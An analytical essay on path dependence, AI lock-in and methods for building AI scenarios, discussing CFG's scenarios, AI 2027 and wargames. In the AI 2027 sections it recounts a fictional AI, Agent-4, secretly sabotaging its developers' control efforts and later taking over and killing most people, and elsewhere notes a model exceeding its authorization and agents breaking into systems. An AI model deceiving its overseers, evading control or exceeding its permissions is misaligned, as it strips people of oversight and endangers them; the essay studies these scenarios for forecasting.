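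At the start of the 1880s, Americans had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. But touch typing, introduced late that decade, was a method for QWERTY from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could cheaply change their keys to suit typists, who could not easily retrain. By about 1905, the main makers of rival machines also offered QWERTY.

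David also thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak had helped patent in 1932. The Navy reported that it recovered the cost of retraining typists on this layout within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. One fault, according to a critique archived on Yarchive, is that the Navy study measured the Dvorak typists on their first and last days of training but averaged the QWERTY typists' speeds over their first four days and their last four. This made the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller. According to the article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, a more careful study by Earle Strong gave typists on both layouts further training and found no advantage for Dvorak. His Dvorak typists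 had already needed 100 hours to get back to their old speed.

The critics seem to be right that switching to Dvorak isn't worth the trouble. Puffert reports estimates that its advantage is between 2% and about 10%, far below what its promoters claimed. But he notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that rival manufacturers could have taught people to type on their own machines, but didn't show that any did so when it mattered. A keyboard can win because of an early lead and still be nearly as good as the alternatives.

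Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, dispute the idea that the QWERTY layout was an accident. They report that typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* on the 1873 layout would have brought neighbouring type bars together 146 times, against 2,358 times on Dvorak's. This is good evidence that Sholes solved the type-bar problem well, but weaker evidence against path dependence, because modern keyboards have no type bars. Arthur had already suggested that the most common real case is a technology that people adopt for good reasons and can't easily abandon when those reasons disappear.

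Showing that an outcome was path dependent requires showing that another outcome was possible, identifying a mechanism that preserved or enlarged the early lead, and finding evidence that the mechanism was at work at the time. An outcome may have lasted because it was best, so its persistence alone isn't enough. Whether it is worse than the alternatives and whether anyone could have improved it without unacceptable drawbacks are separate questions.

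Comparable cases that started differently are especially useful. There are many among railway gauges, because the first gauge in each region often depended on who happened to be in charge, and later lines copied their neighbours. Puffert finds that wherever a region has since settled on a single gauge, that gauge was one of the earliest. There are fewer such comparisons for keyboards, and there would be none in a world with one superintelligence.

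### Lock-in through AI

Most rulers eventually lose control of what they create, because they die, their successors disagree with them and outsiders interfere. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) could remove these limits. They think AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They leave open whether anybody would do this.

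The philosopher William MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues against the view that, apart from preventing extinction, nothing we do now will matter in the very long run because its effects will fade. His argument requires events that could easily not happen, that have effects lasting about as long as civilization, and that make the future predictably better or worse. Predictability may be the hardest to establish. For example, a war could permanently change who governs the world without anyone knowing in advance whether the change would be for the better.

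The most detailed proposal is a constitution that an AGI enforces. It has five premises.

1. Engineers can give an AGI the goal of enforcing a particular constitution.
2. The AGI can command the police and the armed forces, or these consist of machines that obey the constitution.
3. People can store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident destroys them all.
4. They can reload the original version to check whether later ones still have the same goals.
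5. No rival can overthrow the arrangement.

Giving an AGI exactly the right goal is harder than storing copies of it. GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorization, and a guardian of the constitution would have to do so forever. Reloading the original may also help less than it seems to. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Somebody would still have to explain the modern world to Madison, and his rulings might depend on who explained it.

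Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* concedes that its author's earlier case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked an in-depth technical report. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's forty-page document supplies much of the missing argument that lock-in is feasible. Engineering arguments can't settle the political question of whether people would choose to build a system capable of lock-in.

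MacAskill also considers rulers who never die. He imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. For this to be stable, the copies would have to keep their values and stay loyal to one another. Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed, so his copies might turn on each other. Long-lived people may also change their minds. MacAskill answers that they may become able to edit their own beliefs, so that a zealot could make himself incapable of doubt. This would require both the technology and a willingness to make an irreversible change, and anyone who suspects they might be wrong has a reason to refuse.

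Values could also persist without immortal rulers. If most future minds are AIs, and developers choose what those minds want, each generation could build the next to share its values. Moral progress might then stop even in a democracy. This assumes that the developers have similar views, or that a few of them control the rest. If many groups with different values build AIs, their disagreements could persist too.

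None of these arrangements would last long if new inventions or enemies kept upsetting them. MacAskill expects fewer such shocks once people have made most possible discoveries and leaders have superintelligent advisers. But nobody knows how much is left to discover, and a leader's opponents may have excellent advisers too. Conquest could stop because one power dominates the world, or because defence becomes far easier than attack. MacAskill admits that every past advantage for defenders, such as castles and trenches, was temporary. He suggests that settled star systems might be different and that their first owners could then keep them indefinitely, but this depends on what weapons a future civilization would have, which is unknown.

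A single power could come to dominate if a small lead became decisive. This needn't happen with ordinary exponential growth. If capability doubles every year, a country that is six months ahead is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. MacAskill expects growth to accelerate much faster than that when AI improves AI. To illustrate, suppose that capability is inversely proportional to the time left before a date when it would become infinite, and that the rival follows the same path six months later. Five years before the leader's date, the leader is 1.1 times as capable as its rival. It is 1.5 times as capable one year before that date, and 7 times as capable one month before.

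No real process grows to infinity, so what matters is how long such acceleration lasts. A shortage of chips or electricity could end it early, while the ratio is still small. The rival might also steal the leader's model, which would remove most of the six-month lead at once. An agreement such as the one in *AI 2040* could keep either side from racing ahead.

MacAskill thinks that lock-in could begin before the technology for permanent lock-in exists. A world government that can hold power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this succeeds depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in every stage, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages (about 10,000 years) and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves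 with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has an 81% chance of lasting forever. These figures are invented, but they show why holding power for a decade or two doesn't by itself imply permanence.

MacAskill estimates, by judgement rather than from a model, that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the long-run future is. In *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review of the series that includes the essay, a reader finds his arguments surprisingly robust but suspects that many of the actions he recommends may have no effect. This century could be decisive even if nobody knows which actions would make the long-run future better.

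### Acting early or waiting

The people with the most influence over a path-dependent process often understand it least. Early railway builders mostly wanted to serve local traffic, and many didn't foresee that trains would need to cross a continent. By the time the problems caused by different gauges were obvious, adopting a common gauge meant moving a great deal of track.

A forecaster can quantify this trade-off. Suppose a minister can push AI policy in one of two directions. The right one raises the chance of a good outcome by L percentage points, and the wrong one lowers it by the same amount. If she chooses correctly with probability p, her expected gain is L(2p − 1) percentage points. With invented figures, her options might look like this.

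| Year she acts | Effect of the choice (L) | Chance of choosing correctly (p) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 points | 60% | 4.0 points |
| 2031 | 8 points | 80% | 4.8 points |
| 2036 | 3 points | 95% | 2.7 points |

Waiting until 2031 appears better for her, but if there is a 30% chance that she will no longer control the decision by then, the expected gain from waiting falls to 3.4 points, and she should act now. She should also look for a step she can reverse. If she could cancel a mistaken policy before it did any harm, acting in 2026 would be worth 12 points, because she would keep the 60% chance of gaining 20 points without the 40% chance of losing 20.

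In practice, nobody will give her these numbers, and people often say "the window is closing" to rush others into acting. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to answer the following questions.

- What closes the window, and when? The answer should be a particular event or trend, with a range of dates. Many windows close gradually. Spain could have changed its railway gauge cheaply when it had little track, but Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for doing it in recent times.
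- How reversible is the step? This applies to waiting as well, since a government that does nothing may lose an option that it can't get back.
- What will we learn by waiting? There should be a specific finding that would change the decision and a reason to expect it before the window closes. If every likely finding would lead to the same choice, waiting teaches nothing useful.

The tracking of AI chips in *AI 2040* is a good example of a choice that may matter more if made early. Chips may gradually become harder to trace as more of them change hands. A government can easily abandon a register it turns out not to need, but it may never find chips that nobody recorded. If it waited, it would learn whether better algorithms will make giant data centres unnecessary. If they do, an early register will have wasted some money, and if not, a late one may miss the chips that matter. The case for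 starting a register early is therefore fairly strong. The case for moving all the chips into jointly audited data centres early is weaker, because that would cost far more and be much harder to undo.

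## Building a set of scenarios

A minister deciding whether to put every AI chip in an audited data centre needs several scenarios, because the right choice could depend on which future occurs. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives the usual standards. Each scenario should be plausible (possible, even if unlikely), internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge what the organization already expects. The scenarios should also differ in structure rather than be variations on one story.

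These standards can conflict, because a future that challenges the minister's expectations will often strike her as implausible. They also don't provide a way to come up with scenarios. Forecasters mostly use one of four methods: they cross the possible outcomes of two uncertainties, write a story forward one period at a time, combine the settings of many variables, or ask people to play governments and companies and watch what they choose.

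### Crossing two uncertainties

In the quickest method, a group lists everything that might shape the outcome. It picks the two factors it finds most important and least predictable, gives each two extreme values, and draws them as the axes of a square. Each corner is the outline of a scenario, and somebody then writes a story that leads from the present to that corner.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's work before the 1973 oil shock. One axis is whether the oil-producing states act together, and the other is whether the Middle East stays at peace. If war breaks out while the producers are united, they can impose an embargo. If the producers are divided and there is no war, oil keeps flowing and economies keep growing. They develop only these two of the four combinations. A third, with united producers and no war, was close to what Shell's planners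 took as the normal course of events.

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios arranged on two axes. The first axis is the speed of progress. Either automated research leads quickly to general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and leaves narrower systems. The second is whether one dominant developer or many competing ones build the most advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings.

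| Scenario | Main story | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses | Cheap, useful AI for everyone, or a wave of automated hacking |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate with capable agents | Growth that leaves workers behind, or firms that governments can't challenge |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident slows development | Controlled progress, or a pause that gives way to competition |
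| Arms Race | The United States and China compete through state-backed projects | War, or a lasting division of the world |
| Take-off | AI rapidly improves itself | Loss of human control, or advanced AI spread across many developers |

CFG's team built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no variables, which is why there are five instead of the four that the two-axis method would produce. The map resembles the product of that method, but its axes only show readers roughly how the scenarios relate to one another. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) concede in *Advanced AI* that the dimensions "are not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate.

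Neither axis measures whether rival governments cooperate, which is the main difference between CFG's Diplomacy and Arms Race scenarios. In both, CFG assumes that the computing power used in the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 3.25 a year, and its estimates of how far AI automates research are the same until 2027. The axes also don't show whether developers can control their systems or keep criminals from misusing them.

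Plateau has two endings that share a place on the map but differ greatly, and the one in which the technology succeeds is worse. In early 2027 a company called FrontierAI begins a last, enormous training run, with five times the computing power of any earlier public model. In one ending, the run disappoints and investors flee, but people gradually get good use out of modest, cheap systems. In the other, the run succeeds, and four months later a rival publishes a comparable agent that anyone can download. By December a group of researchers has broken its safeguards, and criminals are soon using uncensored versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

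Whether the training run works is uncertain but hardly contingent. The contingent steps come later, when the rival decides to publish its model and governments decide not to restrict it. A minister who stopped reading at the training run would conclude that she could only wait for the result.

Two axes can also mislead when one affects the other. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading company may pull further ahead, so fast progress could concentrate development. The corner with fast progress and many equal developers would then be hard to reach, although the square gives it as much space as any other corner. The group should ask what could keep both conditions true at once. CFG wrote an ending for Take-off in which both are true, after competitive open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from DeepSeek and Alibaba suggested how rivals might keep up.

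Drawing two squares gets around the limit of two axes. CEPS's *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (2025) describes an exercise that did this. The axes for the world at large were whether countries coordinate their governance of AI and whether markets or governments drive research. The axes for the technology were whether progress is exponential or logarithmic and whether AI automates or augments human work. Together the two squares allow 16 combinations, more than most readers could keep apart.

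Scenarios can also vary along a single axis. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, from the German appliedAI Institute, compares three projections for the next 36 months that differ only in how fast AI improves. Because only one can come true, the institute can assign each a probability, and in August 2026 it put the probability of a plateau at 5%. But this axis leaves out who controls AI and what they do with it.

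### Writing forward one period at a time

To write *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo described 2022, used that description as the starting point for 2023, and continued year by year. *AI 2027* was written similarly, beginning with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until it reached an ending. The team then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he began the first version in early 2024, over a year before publication.

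Writing a scenario as a story forces the writer to work out steps that a yes-or-no variable such as "China steals the leading model" leaves out. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence agencies think they can probably steal the model only once, because the American company will notice and tighten its security. They can take the current model or wait for a better one, but by then the security may be too good. A government that wanted to prevent the theft would learn more from this dilemma than from being told only that the theft happens.

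In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and by early 2027 its systems have almost fully automated coding. China then steals one of its models and is soon only a few months behind. By September, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and is secretly working against the company. The company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their attempts to control it, but no proof. Someone leaks their warning to the New York Times, and the government increases its control over the company.

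The two endings diverge when a committee of government officials and company leaders votes on whether to keep racing or slow down. In one, they keep racing, and the AI designs successors that share its goals instead of humanity's. By 2030, AI runs nearly everything and kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and switch to a safer way of building AI, and it works. AI Futures Project's *Our first project* calls that ending "utopia (sort of)".

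The team wrote the race ending first and thought it more likely. Lifland says they added the slowdown ending to see what success would look like and which decisions would lead to it, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They also tried to write a slowdown that would succeed even if a few months weren't enough to make AI safe, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Their failure shows what five writers found believable, not what is possible. *AI 2040* has a long slowdown because it stipulates that America makes good choices.

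The team gave up on the longer slowdown, so the two endings differ in more than the vote. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and a few months happen to be enough. The team didn't write an ending in which the committee votes the same way and the safer method fails. If a few months had a 30% chance of being enough (an invented figure), voting to slow down would lead to the good ending only 30% of the time. A reader who compares only the two published endings might think that the vote alone saves humanity.

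Readers also misunderstand the title. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose she gives a 5% chance to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she sees only a 23% chance of the event happening by the end of that year. Her median is 2030. These figures are invented, but 2030 was also Lifland's median for an AI that could do all the work of a top company's best programmer.

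One fault of writing a scenario period by period is that early assumptions become hard to change. Kokotajlo's median was close to the story's timeline when the team began, but it had moved later by the time they published. Lifland explains that they could adjust the computing figures at any time, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they made few such changes. The dates in a detailed scenario may therefore reflect older forecasts than the publication date suggests.

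A writer who always picks the most likely next event also ends up with too few surprising events. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any given month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%, and there are many kinds of wild event. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more of them, although critics would then have called each one far-fetched.

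Writing a concrete scenario also means committing to details the writers don't think are likely. The team had to give Agent-4 particular goals, so they chose their best candidate, a drive for knowledge, influence and survival, even though they thought it was probably wrong. Lifland recalls giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

### Objections to *AI 2027*

Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have objected that the story needs a long series of events to go a particular way, and the whole series is less likely than any single event in it. Lifland accepts this for the details, but replies that any future will contain many unlikely details and that the team tried to choose the most likely option on the largest questions, such as timing, the AI's loyalty and government involvement.

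This is a fair defence of the particulars, but the answer to Marcus depends on which steps in the story the ending requires. The AI kills people with a biological weapon, but Lifland thinks it would have happened some other way without one, because by then people have handed control of almost everything to systems that don't share their goals. Without the theft of OpenBrain's model, the race would be less close, but it might still happen. If AI couldn't greatly speed up AI research, however, there would be no superintelligence in 2027 and no reason for an emergency vote. Disputing that assumption is a much stronger criticism than multiplying the probabilities of thirty incidental events.

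The physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the model behind the dates. The model uses an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In one version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take 5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 50 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting length.

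This makes the forecast depend surprisingly little on how good today's systems are. The model reaches tasks of about a month's work (10,000 minutes) in 31 months if it starts from 15-minute tasks, and in 40 months if it starts from 15-second tasks. Starting with tasks one-sixtieth as long therefore adds only nine months, whereas it would add about thirty if every doubling took five months.

The team replied that some such curve must be right if AI ever outperforms people on tasks of every length, because its horizon is then infinite by definition. This is true, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the dates depend on both. In July 2025 the team updated its forecast, moving the median a year and a half later, but still regarded 2027 as a serious possibility.

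Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that in the story the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. He thinks the same advances in biology and computing should also give people better vaccines and filters and more secure software. Lifland's point about overdetermination answers only part of this objection, because it applies once people have given the AI control. Buterin's objection is partly that people with better defences and their own AI tools might never become so helpless. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect could strengthen or weaken his argument, since it would delay both the handover of control and the defences.

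### Combining the settings of many variables

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer, developed morphological analysis in the 1940s to search through all the forms a thing could take. A forecaster lists the variables that matter and the values each one can have, considers every combination, and throws out those that make no sense. CFG used this method to build its set of scenarios in roughly five steps.

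1. The team listed 25 variables that could change major decisions about AI.
2. They cut these to nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible.
3. They defined each one as a yes-or-no question. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold.
4. They considered all the combinations and discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.
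5. They grouped the rest into about ten stories, wrote each one year by year, and revised them with a group of 20 outside experts.

Nine yes-or-no variables have 2⁹, or 512, combinations, too many to consider carefully one by one. Forecasters can check small groups of variables instead. Nine variables make 36 pairs, and each pair has four settings, so 144 checks cover every pair. If one of these settings is impossible, that rules out a quarter of the 512 combinations. CFG published four rules of this kind (three about pairs and one about a group of three), and applying them literally would leave 210 combinations.

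Checking pairs of values instead of full combinations reduces the work more as the number of variables grows. Twelve variables with three possible values each produce 531,441 combinations but only 594 pairs of values to check. Pairwise checks can miss conflicts that involve three variables at once, so CFG also examined triplets.

The rules for excluding scenarios deserve as much scrutiny as the scenarios. One rule excludes a US-Chinese arms race in a world where AI hasn't automated research, because CFG doubts that governments would treat AI as a national security priority without rapid gains. But governments can also race because they expect such gains later. In *AI 2027*, the most detailed AI scenario, China begins to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026, when AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only 1.5 times as fast. The US doesn't fully commit until later, so the scenario includes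 one side of the race that CFG's rule excludes.

Another rule excludes worlds without a treaty in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the American lead over China is less than a year. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but both can be true if it is Chinese, because America then has no lead. Read literally, the rule therefore excludes worlds in which a Chinese developer leads by a year or more and there is no treaty, a scenario that would matter a great deal to any Western government.

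CFG also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team did this to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought these futures were unlikely. This is a reasonable way to prepare for trouble, but an official using the scenarios to decide whether to ban such models would see more of their dangers than their benefits.

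The earlier cut from 25 variables to nine has similar effects. CFG dropped public backlash because it expected backlash to matter mainly by leading to other things, such as a treaty or an end to building larger models. Jedlička, who thinks popular resistance could be the turning point, would probably have kept it.

For the same reason, forecasters should be careful with conclusions that hold in every scenario of a set. The press release *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* says that all of CFG's scenarios involve significant change. But the team had already removed combinations it found irrelevant, and a quiet future is easy to dismiss that way. It also chose not to assign probabilities to the scenarios, so their agreement can't show that a quiet future is unlikely. CFG's better argument, which doesn't depend on the scenarios, is that today's systems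 could change a great deal even without further breakthroughs.

One remedy is to ask outsiders about the variables. In *AI Alternative Futures*, Kyle Kilian divided the future of AI into dimensions, such as how suddenly capabilities improve, and gave most of them three or four possible conditions. He asked survey participants to rate how likely each condition was and how much it would affect the stability of society. He planned to use their answers to sort a very large number of combinations into broad groups and develop scenarios from those groups. Participants expressed more confidence in a world of many interacting AI systems than in one dominated by a single powerful agent, and considerable concern about systems that seek influence or don't do what their developers intended.

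Such a survey shows which conditions experts take seriously, but it can't show how likely a combination is. Suppose participants give a sudden jump in capability a 30% chance and a failure of control a 40% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 12%. If control fails whenever there is a sudden jump, the chance of both is 30%. The separate ratings are the same in both cases, so researchers would have to ask about the conditions together.

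Morphological analysis also produces end states without explaining how the world reaches them, and the order of events can matter. In the oil example, a producers' embargo and a split among the producers are each possible, but the embargo can't continue after the split. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program that builds sequences of events instead. It starts from a description of the present and a list of possible actions, each with conditions that must hold before it can happen. It then finds every outcome, familiar or not, that those actions can produce within a fixed number of steps.

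They tested the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ (32,768) possible combinations of wars between them. With at most five events, the program produced eight scenarios, which together put five of the 15 pairs at war. Three wars broke out among these countries by January 2026, all between pairs the program had put at war. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three.

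That is better than chance, but a person who listed the five most hostile pairs might have done just as well. The researchers also designed the program after the wars had started, so knowing about them could have influenced the design. In a separate test on shipping routes, the program found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages the diversion caused in January 2024.

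### Letting people make the choices

When one person writes a scenario, they can make every government and company act to suit the plot. In a role-play, each is represented by a player who wants to win, or at least to avoid losing. The organizers give each player goals, resources and some private information. The players then act in rounds, bargaining in public or plotting in secret, and a facilitator decides the results of their actions.

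Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and his colleagues developed a game of this kind called Intelligence Rising. Teams represent governments and leading AI companies, and decide what research to fund and what policies to follow as AI becomes more powerful. In 2024 the designers described what they saw in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilizing. Teams often reached international agreements but found it hard to keep them robust. Theft and sabotage through computer networks mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game.

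The agreements are the game's most useful finding for judging a deal like the one in *AI 2040*. A writer who doubts that rivals will cooperate can leave a treaty out of a scenario, but players in the game often wanted one because they could see where the race was heading. Their difficulties came after they had agreed, when each team had reasons to suspect another of cheating. This suggests that forecasters should spend less time on whether governments will sign an agreement and more on whether it will last.

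A game's outcome only suggests what real leaders might do, because players risk nothing when they take a chance or make a concession. Players often already worry about AI, so they may reach for a treaty sooner than a real president would. The rules also affect the outcome. If the designers make hacking easy and effective, players will hack, and a finding that cybersecurity is important will reflect that design choice. The 43 games also share one set of assumptions about how AI works, so they aren't independent samples of the future.

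Organizers can check for some of this by changing one thing at a time. If agreements collapse no matter who plays Beijing, the game's incentives are a more likely explanation than the players' personalities. If they collapse only when the rules make cheating hard to detect, the result depends on inspection. A single game can't separate these explanations, but it can reveal a move nobody had thought of.

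Role-play works well as a source of material for other methods. For example, a writer who has seen several players refuse to do what a draft scenario assumes has a good reason to change the draft. *AI 2027* drew material from its tabletop exercises, and AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offers to run the exercise for other groups.

### Choosing futures and keeping them current

Forecasters can also choose a future because others have neglected it. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, did this in its AI Pathways project, which follows two futures up to 2035. In one, developers focus on powerful tools that people control, rather than on independent agents. In the other, defensive technologies advance fastest and no single group controls AI. People often mentioned both ideas, but few had worked out what they would look like in practice. A detailed scenario lets people check whether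 a neglected future is coherent, though it doesn't make that future more likely.

A lasting slowdown in progress also needs a written scenario. Sarma and colleagues think another "AI winter" remains plausible and would change which questions matter, but they don't develop the idea. CFG's Plateau scenario at least gives planners a description they can dispute.

Assumptions about how readers will act also matter. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, combined six uncertainties into five futures and assumed no policy response from the UK government. Officials can therefore test a policy by adding it to each future and asking what would change.

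The office also warns that its scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, since the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another. That is realistic, but it means nobody can assign the five scenarios probabilities that add up to 100%. An author who wants such probabilities has to design the scenarios so that only one of them can happen.

AI scenarios also go out of date quickly. The Government Office for Science says it redid its 2023 scenarios because capabilities, investment, adoption and geopolitics had all changed so much. CFG says in its methodology that even a month or two of events can substantially alter a projected path. In Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, a July 2026 report to its funders, CFG describes revisiting the assumptions behind each of its scenarios as AI developed.

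### How scenarios have fared

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* has done well for a story written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted that models would improve by reasoning in steps and using more computing power when they answer, that America would impose sweeping controls on AI chip exports, and that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run. *AI 2027* lists these successes but also says that the story "got many things wrong".

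A list of successes doesn't show how many predictions there were. In early 2025 Jonny Spicer went through the story's claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged more than half completely correct. This is impressive, since Kokotajlo had offered the story as one way things might go. Some of his misses were on timing. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta announced a strong player in November 2022. His predictions about society were less accurate. He imagined AI-driven propaganda and censorship dividing the internet into separate ideological territories, which hasn't happened on nearly that scale.

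*AI 2027* graded its own predictions for 2025, which were right about the direction of events but too early. It estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story, and later put the figure nearer 75%. At 65%, a measure that rose by 100 points in the story would have risen by 65 in reality.

A reader can adjust the story's dates to match. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and has AI surpass the best human coders 23 months later, in March 2027, and become superintelligent after 32 months, in December 2027. At 65% of that pace, AI would reach these milestones in March 2028 and May 2029, and at 75%, in autumn 2027 and autumn 2028. These dates assume that events keep running late by the same proportion, but the delay could grow or shrink. The later part of the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, and *AI 2027* estimates that this stage could go up to about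 five times faster or slower than it describes.

CFG's Plateau has been less accurate so far. In it, progress has levelled off by late 2026 and investors are losing interest in larger models. In reality, companies delayed new models that autumn, partly because they weren't sure they could control or secure them. A slowdown could still come, but it would begin under different conditions from those in the scenario.

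The early success of *AI 2027* is evidence for both of its endings, but it doesn't favor one over the other, because they share the same history up to the committee's vote. Suppose a reader initially gives the world a 10% chance of reaching a vote like the one in the story and, if it does, a 60% chance that the committee keeps racing. The race ending then has a probability of 6% and the slowdown ending 4%. If the early chapters come true and she raises the chance of reaching the vote to 40%, the endings rise to 24% and 16%, but the odds between them are still three to two.

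Even this may give the early chapters too much credit, because predicting them takes different knowledge from predicting the endings. AI 2027 bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and describes everything after 2026 as much less grounded. The endings depend on an AI system's goals, how a frightened committee votes and whether a new safety method works in time. A forecaster who is very good at extending trends may be no better than anyone else at predicting these things.

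An event is evidence about the endings only if it is more likely on the way to one than to the other. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a small piece of evidence, since they show that a leading company will stop training for a few weeks after its agents have broken into other people's systems. But OpenBrain's committee has to decide based on ambiguous signs, with a Chinese rival close behind, and a pause of a few weeks wouldn't be enough.

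## Correcting for hindsight and vivid stories

A reader of *AI 2027* can misjudge the committee vote in two opposite ways. If she is certain that competition always wins, she may decide that the committee was bound to keep racing and dismiss the story's other ending. Or she may find both endings so vivid that she gives each a high probability and leaves almost none for futures that nobody has described. Forecasters make both errors, and some habits that protect against the first make the second worse.

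### How the past comes to look inevitable

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, after learning how it turned out. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested it in *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975). Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students how likely various results were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the students to recall their answers. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

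Experts are also prone to hindsight bias. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* recounts that many of the experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. An expert who wrongly remembers being right has no reason to change her methods, and she will also underestimate how many other outcomes once seemed possible.

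Another reason scholars see few alternatives is that they have already explained what happened. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, surveyed scholars of world politics about close calls, which are claims that history could easily have taken a very different course. Some were committed to a covering law, a general rule that explains many cases. One such law might be that nuclear weapons stop the states that own them from fighting each other. Anyone who believes this can explain why the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended peacefully, and a story in which the crisis nearly ended in war threatens that explanation.

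Scholars with such commitments were more likely to reject close calls that conflicted with those commitments. Scholars with a high need for closure, who prefer a definite explanation to an open question, were also more likely to do so. These scholars could use any of the three challenges to a claimed branch. For example, they could grant that an event could have gone otherwise but deny that this would have mattered.

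The surveys alone don't show that these scholars were wrong. If nuclear deterrence works as well as some of them think, the missile crisis was less dangerous than it looked. Tetlock's earlier *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* (1998) gives better evidence of bias, because it shows experts changing their standards. They rejected close calls that challenged their view of the past but accepted ones that excused their own failed forecasts. For example, someone who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union could say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Both tendencies were strongest among experts who wanted closure and simplicity.

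The experts in *Expert Political Judgment* also often excused their failed forecasts as nearly right. According to Collins, almost none of them applied the same excuse to people who had made the opposite forecast. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores in several ways to allow for such excuses, but the experts who most needed the help still did worse than the rest.

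Forecasters who say they were nearly right are sometimes correct. In 1995, Quebec voted to stay in Canada by about one percentage point, so anyone who had forecast the opposite result could fairly make that claim. A forecaster can test her own excuse by asking whether she would accept it from a rival. She can also estimate the size of her error, as the AI Futures Project did when it estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Other people can check that figure again later, which they can't do with a claim like "we were right but early".

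### What happens when experts imagine the alternatives

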